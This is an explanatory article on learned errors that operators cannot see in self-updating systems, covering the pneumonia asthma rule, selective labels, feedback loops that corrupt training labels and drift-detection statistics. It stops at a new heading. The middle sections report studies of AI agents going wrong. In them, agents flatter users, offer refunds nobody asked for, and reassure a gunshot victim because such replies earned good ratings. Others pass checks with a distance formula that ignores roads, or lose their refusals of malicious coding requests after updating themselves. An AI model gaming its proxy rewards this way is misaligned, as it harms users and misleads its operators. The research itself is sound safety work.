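# Detecting and correcting learned errors that operators cannot observe in self-updating systems

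## Learned errors, self-updating systems and what an operator can see

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Programmers write a procedure that fits the system to data, such as records of past patients and whether they survived. The system then turns inputs into outputs according to many regularities that nobody wrote by hand, each of which is a *learned rule*. A *learned error* is a learned rule that gives wrong or unwanted results in some cases, even if it scored well in training. The *operator* is the person or body that runs the system and answers for its use, such as a hospital or a bank, and is often not the developer who built it. A *hidden error* is a learned error that does not show in the records the operator has.

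If a system stays the same after release, people can keep testing it for years and gradually learn what it does. The rules of behaviour of a *self-updating system*, however, change during use because it retrains on new data, stores experience, or rewrites its own instructions or code. Each such change is an *update*, whether or not a person ordered or approved it.

### How a system updates itself

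A single line describes one update:

f(t+1) = U(f(t), D(t))

Here f(t) is the system at time t, D(t) is the data it meets in use around that time, including any feedback on how well it did, and U is the procedure that makes the next version from the old system and the new data. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same relation for agents, meaning programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks in several steps. Its definition of a self-evolving agent is fairly strict, requiring that the change come from the agent's own experience, that it last, and that the agent start some of the learning itself. The term "self-updating system" is wider and also covers a hospital model that staff retrain every month on last month's patients, since its operator faces much the same difficulty whoever starts the retraining.

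Applying the formula twice shows where the difficulty comes from:

f(2) = U(U(f(0), D(0)), D(1))

The system in use today depends on the version the developer delivered, f(0), and on every batch of data since. The developer tested f(0), but nobody has tested the current system unless someone tested a later version. The developer may also never have seen the data that shaped it. If the system can rewrite its own code, U may change too.

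*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts updates by whether they change the model, its memory, its tools or its workflow, which is the order of steps or the division of work among several agents. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same categories. For finding errors, it matters more what each change leaves behind to read, which suggests sorting updates slightly differently, into weights, memory, instructions, and code or tools. A workflow then counts as instructions or code, depending on how the system stores it.

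*Weights.* A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors, the weights, adds up the products and applies a smooth function to the sum. The weights persist from one input to the next and hold what the network has learned, while the units compute new numbers, called *activations*, for each input. An update by this route changes the weights. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of an office tower whose elevators learn from traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the control system learns to leave idle elevators waiting there, and when the conference ends the pattern has to change back. The system stores this pattern as changes in the values of its weights, so no line in it reads "wait at floor 34".

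A system can also update itself by adding to its memory while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that stores past cases with the customers' feedback. Customers who received refunds tended to be happier, so the agent begins to offer refunds to people who never asked for one.

A system can edit the written prompt that its language model works from. EvoPrompt, one of the earlier methods that *CoEvolve* (2026) reviews, evolves prompts through variation and selection. Suppose a help desk agent gets better ratings for short replies and therefore adds "answer in two sentences" to its own prompt. Most customers benefit, but a customer who needs a list of safety warnings does not.

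*Code and tools.* An agent can write or fetch code and keep it as a tool for later tasks. In another example from Shao and colleagues, an agent takes useful-looking code from a public repository, and the resulting tool has a backdoor and leaks data.

A person can read a system's instructions and code, and usually its memory, but its weights are only numbers. Readable text doesn't always state the rule the system has learned, however. The refund agent's memory is a list of true statements about past customers, and no entry recommends unrequested refunds. That rule appears only when the language model processes the entries, so part of it is in the weights. Memory can also contain things other than words. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. An engineer could look at every picture and still not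 know which new patch of ground the vehicle will treat as similar to an old one.

### What an operator can inspect

The *internals* of a system are the weights, activations, memory contents and generated code that produce its behaviour. *Black-box access* is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* is the ability to inspect and change the internals as well. An operator can have black-box access to one part of a system and white-box access to another. For example, a company that rents a language model over the internet usually gets black-box access to the model, but the memory store and prompts may sit on its own servers, where it can read and edit them. The company can then directly inspect and change an error that came in through memory, but not one in the weights. White-box access does not guarantee understanding, because a person can have every weight in a network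 and still not know what rule the weights implement.

To show that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what learning machines do, Matthias traced how changes in programming techniques leave their makers less able to see and control how they work. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every statement and can find and fix any mistake. In a symbolic system, such as an expert system that stores facts and if-then rules in a formal language, the programmer no longer decides the order in which the machine applies the rules, but anyone can still read a rule and correct it. With a neural network, people can feed it test cases and watch the output, but they cannot inspect what it has stored or, which Matthias thought even more important, see what is missing.

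Learning in use makes this worse. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, and it continues to do so after it is put into use. According to Matthias, nobody can fully check such a system even from outside, because it keeps changing. A proof that it will eventually reach the best average performance does not help much, because learning by trial and error requires making errors along the way. Programs that evolve other programs put a layer of machine-written code between the programmer and the product. Autonomous agents act when their makers are not watching, so the makers may learn of a fault only much later.

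More than twenty years on, the claim about neural networks is no longer true as Matthias put it. Interpretability research, the study of what a network's internals compute, has given people with white-box access ways to find activation patterns that correspond to things a person can name, and sometimes to change behaviour by changing those patterns. The point about missing knowledge still holds, because nobody can draw up a complete list of what a large network has learned and check it for what is missing.

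The claim about networks that keep changing is partly right. An operator with white-box access can save a copy of the weights and test it for as long as needed. Shao and colleagues did something similar when they let language models train themselves for 200 steps and measured their safety every ten steps. But each result describes the version tested and starts to become outdated with the next update. Better reading of internals does little to help with agents that act out of sight, because whether a maker learns of a fault in time depends on logs and reports.

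### The pneumonia models and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project on cost-effective health care tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers built eight kinds of model from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

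One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that outputs a set of if-then statements. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give a sample rule that predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. A doctor can check a rule like that at a glance. Another was a neural network with 63 inputs, eight units in its middle layer and roughly 600 weights. Although that is tiny by present standards, Cooper and colleagues already remarked that it is difficult to see what a trained network has learned by inspecting it.

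*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced an unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but those the team consulted thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than other people with pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers do not print the rule, so the account of its discovery depends on Caruana, who took part in the work. The pattern itself is better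 supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they fitted a new model to data from the same 14,199 patients.

Two probabilities that look alike explain the error. The models estimated

P(death | findings, the care that the hospital gave)

while the decision about where to treat a patient calls for

P(death | findings, treatment at home).

Cooper and colleagues recognized the gap and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This is false for asthmatics, whose risk was low because of their hospital care. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the error, because those patients had received the same kind of care and asthma was associated with survival among them too. Using the rule that asthma lowers risk would have improved a model's score. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital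 would have measured the two risks separately, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical.

The usual account of the case is that the team gave up a lot of accuracy for a model it could read. Accuracy here means AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, Caruana and colleagues report 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding one weight. On the other dataset, they report a difference of only about 0.02.

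The larger gap probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the same figures from a study with 1,601 training cases, in which "dire outcomes" included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. The network scored 0.863, logistic regression 0.774, and the readable rule learner 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's score. Logistic regression had reached 0.828 with only 1,200 training cases, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing variables had worsened the final fit. On the 14,199 inpatients, all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other.

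The team decided against using the network on patients and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the error sat in a single weight, which a person could set to zero or change from negative to positive. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair the network too, including retraining it without the asthmatic patients. Once the team knew about the rule, black-box access would have been enough to test for it, by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma. The team was worried about rules that nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to rate them as safe to send home.

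The worry was reasonable. The 2015 model adds up a separate curve for each finding, plus a few terms for pairs of findings, so a doctor can examine each curve on its own. It scored 0.857 on the 14,199 patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed the asthma pattern, and they also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana also names heart disease, and notes that the old rule learner had produced no rules about it or chest pain. Reading that model's rules had therefore exposed one error but left others unseen for about twenty years. Caruana believes that the original network had learned these patterns too. This is a plausible inference from the shared data, but nobody confirmed it by inspecting the network.

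Caruana also points out that the asthma rule is right for some uses. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep it, because it makes the forecast more accurate. It becomes an error when somebody uses the forecast to decide who gets that care. The doctors therefore could not have told from the model alone whether the rule was a learned error; they also had to know what the prediction was for.

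The pneumonia models did not update themselves. If the hospitals had retrained them every month, each new D(t) would again have included asthmatic patients who survived because of intensive care, and the next update would have undone the correction to the weight.

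## How updating creates errors and keeps them out of sight

In the pneumonia records, the way doctors treated patients produced the misleading pattern about asthma before any model had influenced care. Once a self-updating system is in use, its outputs help produce the next batch of data. In the formula f(t+1) = U(f(t), D(t)), the data D(t) then also depend on f(t). This creates what engineers call a feedback loop, in which a learned error can shape the evidence that would otherwise correct it.

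### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender sees the financial history of every applicant but learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies this problem of *selective labels*, where a label is the correct answer attached to a training example. The problem also arises in medicine, where only the patients doctors test get a firm diagnosis, and in bail decisions, where a judge can learn whether a defendant reoffends only by releasing them.

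Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in each round, and its model wrongly scores 1,000 of them, all from one group, as bad risks. In fact, 95% of that group would repay. The lender refuses all 1,000 and lends to the other 9,000, of whom 95% repay.

| Decision | Applicants | Would repay | What the lender records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | 9,000 | 8,550 | 8,550 repaid, 450 defaulted |
| Loan refused | 1,000 | 950 | Nothing |

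The lender measures 95% accuracy on the loans it granted, because 8,550 of the 9,000 were repaid. The model was also right about 50 rejected applicants who would have defaulted, so its accuracy over all 10,000 applicants is 86%. Each round the lender rejects about 950 good borrowers, or about 9,500 over ten rounds, and none of these errors appear in its records.

The data for the next update will contain no evidence against the rule, whether or not the lender keeps its old records. If the training set still includes the records that produced the rule, the model learns it again. If the lender trains a new model on granted loans alone, the data include nobody from the group, so the group's score depends on how the model happens to extrapolate from other people.

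Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining a lending model only on the applicants it accepted can move it arbitrarily far from the right model, even if applicants never change their behaviour. In their example, everyone would repay. A single feature x equals −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, and the model has one weight θ, between 0 and a limit B. The lender grants a loan if θx is at least 0. With everyone's outcomes in the training data, the best weight is 0, and the lender accepts everybody. But a lender that starts with any positive weight accepts only the 10%, all of whom repay, and retraining on their records pushes the weight up to B, which can be any size. The example is deliberately extreme, since its model cannot rate both groups highly at once, as most real credit models could. The proof therefore shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

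As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues give each refused applicant a range for the probability of repayment and train the model against the worst case in that range. In their lending experiments, this performed almost as well as retraining on everyone's outcomes. But the guarantee weakens as the ranges get wider, and a lender that has never lent to a group may have little basis for a narrow range.

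Some evidence suggests that the problem matters with real credit data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants. Measuring the gap requires lending to people the model would refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) had data on such loans from a micro-lender that approved some loans at random, and presents this as a unique feature of the study. In the example above, 50 random loans to the refused group would result in about 47 repayments and two or three defaults.

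Police patrols can create a similar loop. Ensign and colleagues modelled it in 2018 as an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each district. Drawing a ball decides where the police go, and a crime they discover there adds another ball of that colour. Even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, according to the summary in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020). Crimes that residents report weaken the effect but cannot remove it on their own. The result is a theorem about a simplified city, not a measurement of a real one.

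### Labels that the system has changed

In lending the outcome is missing, but in a hospital it may be recorded and still be misleading, because staff acted on the prediction. Adam and colleagues consider a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may give the patient palliative care (relief of symptoms) instead of treatment. The patient then dies, and the record shows a correct prediction. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the record shows the error, because a patient who would die whatever the doctors did still dies after treatment.

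The same team's later paper, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, states the process as a rule for the recorded label ŷ:

ŷ = 1 if y = 1, or if y = 0, g = 1 and z = 1; otherwise ŷ = 0.

Here y is the outcome without the model's influence (1 for death), g is the model's yes-or-no prediction, and z is a random draw that equals 1 with probability p. This is the probability that staff follow a false alarm and that doing so proves fatal. At p = 1, every false alarm leads to a death.

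Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and a model raises a false alarm for 20% of the 900 who would live. With p = 1, those 180 also die, so the next training set contains 280 deaths instead of 100, most of them caused by the model's false alarms. Yet the recorded false alarm rate is zero, because everyone the model predicted would die did die, and any further false alarms would also be recorded as correct predictions.

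Adam and colleagues tested the effect of retraining under these conditions using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital from 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers trained models on the earliest years, changed later labels by the rule above and retrained. With clean labels, a model updated every year did much better than one never updated. With contaminated labels, the model that had stayed fixed since 1997 did better.

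AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, might not reveal the damage. In one experiment, the team set a logistic regression model to start with a 20% false alarm rate and reset its cut-off after each update to try to hold that rate. Over 50 updates, the false alarm rate on clean test patients kept rising, while AUC stayed level because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. The team could choose the cut-off only from data that already included the false deaths, and these shifted it.

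How the system updates also matters. A single adjustment on only the newest batch raised false alarms fastest, while refitting on all data, including the original clean records, was among the slowest to raise them. Refitting on only the past year, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with changes at the hospital, was one of the worst choices. An operator may have to choose between following real changes and limiting contamination. Adam and colleagues found the same conflict in 2022, when they extended the work to data on incomes and credit risk. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the system kept its old data, but considerable harm if it discarded them. A deep network that did best on clean labels deteriorated much faster than logistic regression on contaminated ones, because it had the capacity to fit the false labels.

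Finding the false labels afterwards is difficult. The 2022 paper tested three methods, one of which removes each training example in turn to see whether the model improves. On the income data, all three found randomly flipped labels better than chance, but they did worse on labels the model had flipped. On the credit data, none of them beat chance at finding labels the model had flipped. This makes sense, because these false labels fall on exactly the people the model already rated as high risk, so they seem to confirm its predictions. On the hospital data in both papers, the remedy that worked best was a crude one, which leaves every new patient with a predicted death out of the next update. The system then learns nothing from what happens to the patients it flags.

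In their first paper, Adam and colleagues also propose a warning sign: a sudden rise, after a model's release, in the share of recorded deaths it had predicted. When they trained a model on only 100 patients, with a false alarm rate of 20%, the test needed 30 new patients to detect the loop, and by then the false alarm rate had reached 46%. With 1,000 training patients, the test needed 20 new ones, and the false alarm rate was still about 19%. A model that had really improved would cause the same rise, so someone would still have to find out which had happened. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing staff its predictions, cannot reveal the loop because the predictions don't change anyone's care.

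Correct predictions can also contaminate labels. If a model rightly warns that a patient may die and the warning leads to treatment that works, the patient's survival is recorded as a model error. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that updating a risk score that already guides interventions leaves it miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities no longer match what happens. Retraining a hospital's model on such records could by itself recreate the asthma error, because the better staff responded to warnings about a group, the safer the next model would rate that group.

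Both hospital papers report simulations, and most of their experiments assume the worst case, in which every false alarm leads to a death. Real doctors often disagree with a model, and many patients would survive a poor decision. In the 2020 experiments, false alarms grew more slowly when doctors followed only half of the predictions. There is little evidence from systems in use. The 2022 paper cites Malik's analysis of house-price estimates on Zillow, an American property website. Malik found that overestimates pushed prices up, which amplified the errors. The analysis was retrospective and covered house prices, so it gives no rate for hospitals.

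### Scores that stand in for the goal

An update needs a measure of success, and operators usually pick one that is easy to collect, such as a customer's rating or a test result. This measure is a *proxy reward* if it stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Updating strengthens behavior that raises the proxy, even when that behavior doesn't serve the goal. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that drew partly on users' ratings made ChatGPT flatter them.

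The agent that learned to offer unrequested refunds comes from a series of tests by Shao and colleagues. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. Seven leading language models then handled a new request with access to this memory. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other top models did what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memory, they never did so. In one medical case, the agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing, because earlier patients had given good feedback on reassurance.

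The team wrote these memories to tempt the models, so the 60% is weak evidence of how often such memories form by themselves. In a more informative test, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and checked the agent's behaviour every ten rounds. It was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating shortly before. A single event was apparently enough to cause the decline, so an operator who checks at long intervals could see good results right up to the failure. The test covered only one simulated agent in one setting, though.

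The proxy can also be a respectable technical benchmark. In another experiment, a program rearranged an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its score on a set of coding problems. The best workflow produced three solutions independently and combined them. Although this design looked harmless, the share of harmful coding requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share it carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which was often the one that worked when the request was for malicious software. The coding score did not measure refusals, so it could not show that they had fallen.

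An accurate check can still reward the wrong method. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested agents that browse websites and write notes for themselves after each task. The researchers deliberately gave the agent the true pass or fail result for every task, but that result did not show how the agent had reached its answer. Some tasks asked for the distance or travel time between two places, which the agent was supposed to get from a map site's route planner. When the site failed to load, the agent sometimes used the Haversine formula instead, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to pass. The agent then saved the formula as a useful strategy, and the earlier it did so in a run, the more often it used the formula later.

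### Data and memory that the system makes for itself

Some systems also write their own training material. In the Absolute Zero method, a language model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and adjusts its weights according to the results. When Shao and colleagues used this method, the share of safe responses to harmful requests declined gradually in both models. They stress that such a decline can occur even when the self-made data contain nothing openly harmful. A filter for dangerous content would therefore have found nothing to remove. The decline probably occurs because the same weights support many behaviours, and training on coding problems does nothing to maintain refusals. The team saw a related loss in an agent that operates a computer and designs its own practice tasks. At first it avoided phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, but after training itself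 it clicked on them.

Memory can have a similar effect even when the weights are fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems three times and write down the strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4% without them, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. Because the comparison agent had no notes, part of the drop in refusals may come from the longer prompt full of coding advice rather than from any particular strategy in it.

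Reused tools can carry errors from one job to the next. In 25 paired tasks, an agent first met a harmless request, such as unpacking an archive file, and could save the program it wrote. It then met a similar but risky request, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite files outside its folder. Averaged over eight language models, the agent acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes this was because the saved program was faulty, and sometimes because the agent used a sound program but skipped a check that the new situation needed. Agents were also poor at judging other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular public projects, the best of six models refused to turn them into tools only 7.28% of the time.

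Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs. They gave one model extra safety training after its self-training. They told the agents with memory to treat their notes as references, not rules, and added a safety reminder to the workflow's combining step.

| What the update changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
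| Memory of coding strategies | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past cases and feedback | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

For memory and workflow, the repairs recovered only about a quarter of the losses the updates caused. A warning worked better against malicious outside code, raising the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%, but the model still accepted almost a third of the code. For tools that agents write themselves, the team proposed scanning each new tool and checking it again before every reuse, but did not test this.

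These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report on thirteen newer models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, revisits the memory and tool risks. It found that bad shortcuts from memory and unsafe reuse of tools persisted at levels it calls non-negligible, and it judges that safety reminders in the prompt give only superficial protection. The report comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as the earlier study and shares some of its authors, so it extends the finding to newer models but is not an independent check. More reassuringly, agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents can pick up habits from each other's posts, did not seem to become less safe. Nobody has published a rate for such failures among the agents that companies run, and the tests described here cannot supply one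 because researchers designed them to provoke failures.

Ye and colleagues at Salesforce, working independently of the Shanghai group, tested whether learning from memory makes agents better at all. They ran two published methods three times each on three sets of web tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs than for the same agent without memory. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points with memory. Small accidents early in a run affect what the agent writes down, and its notes then affect everything that follows. Two copies of one agent can therefore learn different rules, so testing one copy is weak evidence about the other.

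The order of the tasks mattered even more. On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, the better method raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard. That gain is small enough to be chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. On a second set of tasks, which involve images, it still did slightly better than no memory in both shuffled orders. But users do not send requests from easy to hard, so a method that improves results when a developer tests it in that order can make them worse in use.

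The notes explain some of this. The program that wrote them had no information that the agent could only use a browser, and it kept recommending programming interfaces the agent could not use. In one task, the agent had to show something for jaw grinding, meaning a mouth guard from the online shop. The agent advised seeing a dentist, failed, and noted that it should gather more details about the patient before giving medical guidance. Giving the note-writer the scoring criteria, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. Ye and colleagues do not know what causes the rest. Their main experiments used one language model, GPT-5-mini, although smaller tests with two others gave broadly similar results.

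All these notes were in plain English, and anyone with access to the memory could have read the entry about the Haversine formula. But the agents wrote so many notes that even the researchers, who were looking for mistakes, could read only some of them.

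## Detecting errors from outcomes and run-time checks

An operator who cannot read everything a system has learned can still count its mistakes. If a program that sorts invoices starts to misfile them, anyone who knows where the invoices belonged can see the error rate rise without looking inside the program. *Drift* is a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, and a drift detector is a method that raises an alarm about it. Researchers designed most drift detectors for a fixed model in a changing world, but they respond the same way when the world stays the same and an update makes the model worse.

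### Watching the error rate

In *Learning with Drift Detection*, Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) proposed the Drift Detection Method, which needs the correct answer soon after each decision. After i cases, p_i is the share that the system got wrong. The standard deviation of p_i, also called its standard error, measures how far chance alone tends to move it:

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i) / i)

The method stores the values p_min and s_min from the point at which p_i + s_i was lowest. It gives a warning when

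p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

and an alarm when

p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min.

Suppose the lowest point was an error rate of 5% after 1,000 cases. Then s_min is about 0.7 percentage points, the warning level is 6.4% and the alarm level is 7.1%. After an alarm, the method trains a new model on only the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls back before it reaches the alarm level, the method doesn't replace the model.

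Gama and colleagues tested the method on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, where nobody knew when drift had occurred. A model trained on all the past data got 18.7% of the last day's price movements wrong. A model trained on the data the method selected got 10.4% wrong, which equalled the best result the researchers found by training on 134 periods and checking each model against the test answers. The method never raised an alarm on census data from a single point in time, where there should be no drift.

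Because p_i averages over a long history, it moves slowly after a long stable period. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes later variants that deal with this. For example, RDDM discards old cases and recalculates its levels from recent ones, and FHDDM compares the error rate in a short recent window with the lowest rate seen so far.

None of these changes helps with an error that was present before monitoring began. The asthma rule, for example, would have been part of p_min from the first day. The method also cannot correct for false labels that a system's own decisions produce. In the simulated hospital with fatal false alarms, a monitor of recorded errors would have shown an improvement. Because the method retrains after an alarm, it could also train the next version on these false labels.

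Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data decide how far back to look. Their method, ADWIN, keeps recent results in a window and tries different ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It looks for a split where

|older mean − newer mean| ≥ ε, with ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ) and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here n is the total number of results and δ is the false alarm probability that the operator accepts. When ADWIN finds such a split, it drops the oldest results until no split shows a difference that large. With δ = 0.05 and two halves of 1,000 results each, the error rates must differ by about 11 percentage points. With 100,000 in each half, about 1.3 points are enough. A tighter version of the bound uses the observed variance, which helps when errors are rare.

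ADWIN has guarantees about missed changes as well as false alarms. The point where it cuts the window also suggests when the trouble began, so the operator of a self-updating system can look up which update took effect around then.

### Checking after every case

Operators want to check results continuously, but an ordinary statistical test is designed for only one look. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed the problem by applying an ordinary test with a 10% false alarm rate to random sequences whose true average never changed. The test kept to that rate when they looked once, but when they looked repeatedly as the data came in, the share of sequences with at least one false alarm soon rose above 10%. An operator can divide the 10% among the planned looks, but each look then requires much stronger evidence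 to raise an alarm, so real changes take longer to detect.

Their own method stays valid however often someone looks. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε.

U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate before release, computed from a labelled test set. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since release, and ε is the rise the operator will tolerate. L_t must hold at every time t simultaneously, with a total failure probability of δ_T. If U fails with probability δ_S, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This is because, when both bounds hold and the true rise is within the tolerance, L_t is at most the true average, which is at most U + ε, so the alarm cannot go off.

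Betting shows how a bound can hold at all times. A gambler who starts with 1 euro, places only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros, however long the game lasts. A statistician can treat each new result as the outcome of a bet against the claim that the error rate is acceptable. If the imaginary euro ever grows to 20, the claim is probably false. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds of this kind for data whose average stays constant, and a related type for data that keep drifting. Their guarantee requires independent cases and a limit on the size of any single error, but no assumption about how the data change.

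The tolerance ε matters because many changes in the data do no harm. In one test, the researchers gave blurred, scribbled-over or slightly shifted digits to a neural network trained on clean handwritten ones. Only shifting consistently reduced the network's accuracy, though it is probably the change that would bother a person least. A detector that measured only how unusual the images were could have flagged the wrong ones.

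The guarantee makes detection slower. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows, for a related method, that the expected delay is longer when the change raises the error by less. Averaging the error over all cases since release adds to the delay. Suppose a system has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 cases and an update then raises it to 15%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the running average passes the limit of 10% only after another 1,000 cases.

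An operator can avoid this by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any test. The chance of an eventual false alarm is then no longer small, but Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the first one takes at least 1/δ steps on average. Starting a new test only when an update takes effect would require far fewer tests but would miss drift that begins between updates.

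### When correct answers come late or not at all

These methods also work when labels arrive late, but they detect errors later. A lender that retrains every month and needs a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted will make about twelve updates before it has evidence about the first. By then, the model that made the bad decisions is no longer in use, and its successors may have inherited the error.

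Some methods try to estimate accuracy without any new labels. Suppose a model is right about 98% of younger patients and 80% of older ones, and one patient in ten is older. Its overall accuracy is 96.2%. If older patients later make up half the total, the operator can calculate that accuracy will fall to 89%, assuming the model is still right about 80% of older patients. If a new treatment has changed which of them recover, the estimate is wrong. The operator cannot detect this from the unlabelled records, because they contain the patients' ages but not the correct answers.

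This example assumes *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not. Other methods assume *label shift*, where each answer becomes more or less common but cases with the same answer look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that a disease can break both assumptions, because it becomes more common in an epidemic and its symptoms change as the virus mutates or people get partly effective vaccines. Nobody can verify either assumption from unlabelled data.

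A model's own confidence is another possible substitute for labels. If its confidence matches its accuracy, about 900 of every 1,000 answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. But a model can be very confident in a wrong rule.

A few labels can do much of the work of many. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to supply answers for the unlabelled cases, and then correct its mistakes with the true labels they have. In its basic form, the estimate is

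error rate = A + (B − C)

where A is the error rate on unlabelled cases according to the second model, B is the true error rate on the labelled cases, and C is the error rate on those same labelled cases according to the second model. If A is 4%, B is 7% and C is 5%, the estimate is 6%. A bad second model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

The team tested this on images that gradually became noisier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a method that used only the labelled images at about 800, while a method without labels raised none during the test. The team also tested a small language model that faced harder questions from step 200. Its true error passed the limit at step 280, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500,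 compared with about 530 for labels alone. A stronger second model, GPT-4.1, brought the alarm forward to about 450. These gains are modest, and the main settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter false-alarm limit would have delayed all the alarms.

*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes a similar approach for systems that receive labels only occasionally, training a second model to predict the first model's errors.

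The correction works only if the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. A lender's labelled cases are not a random sample unless it also lends to some randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse.

### A failure in one case in a thousand

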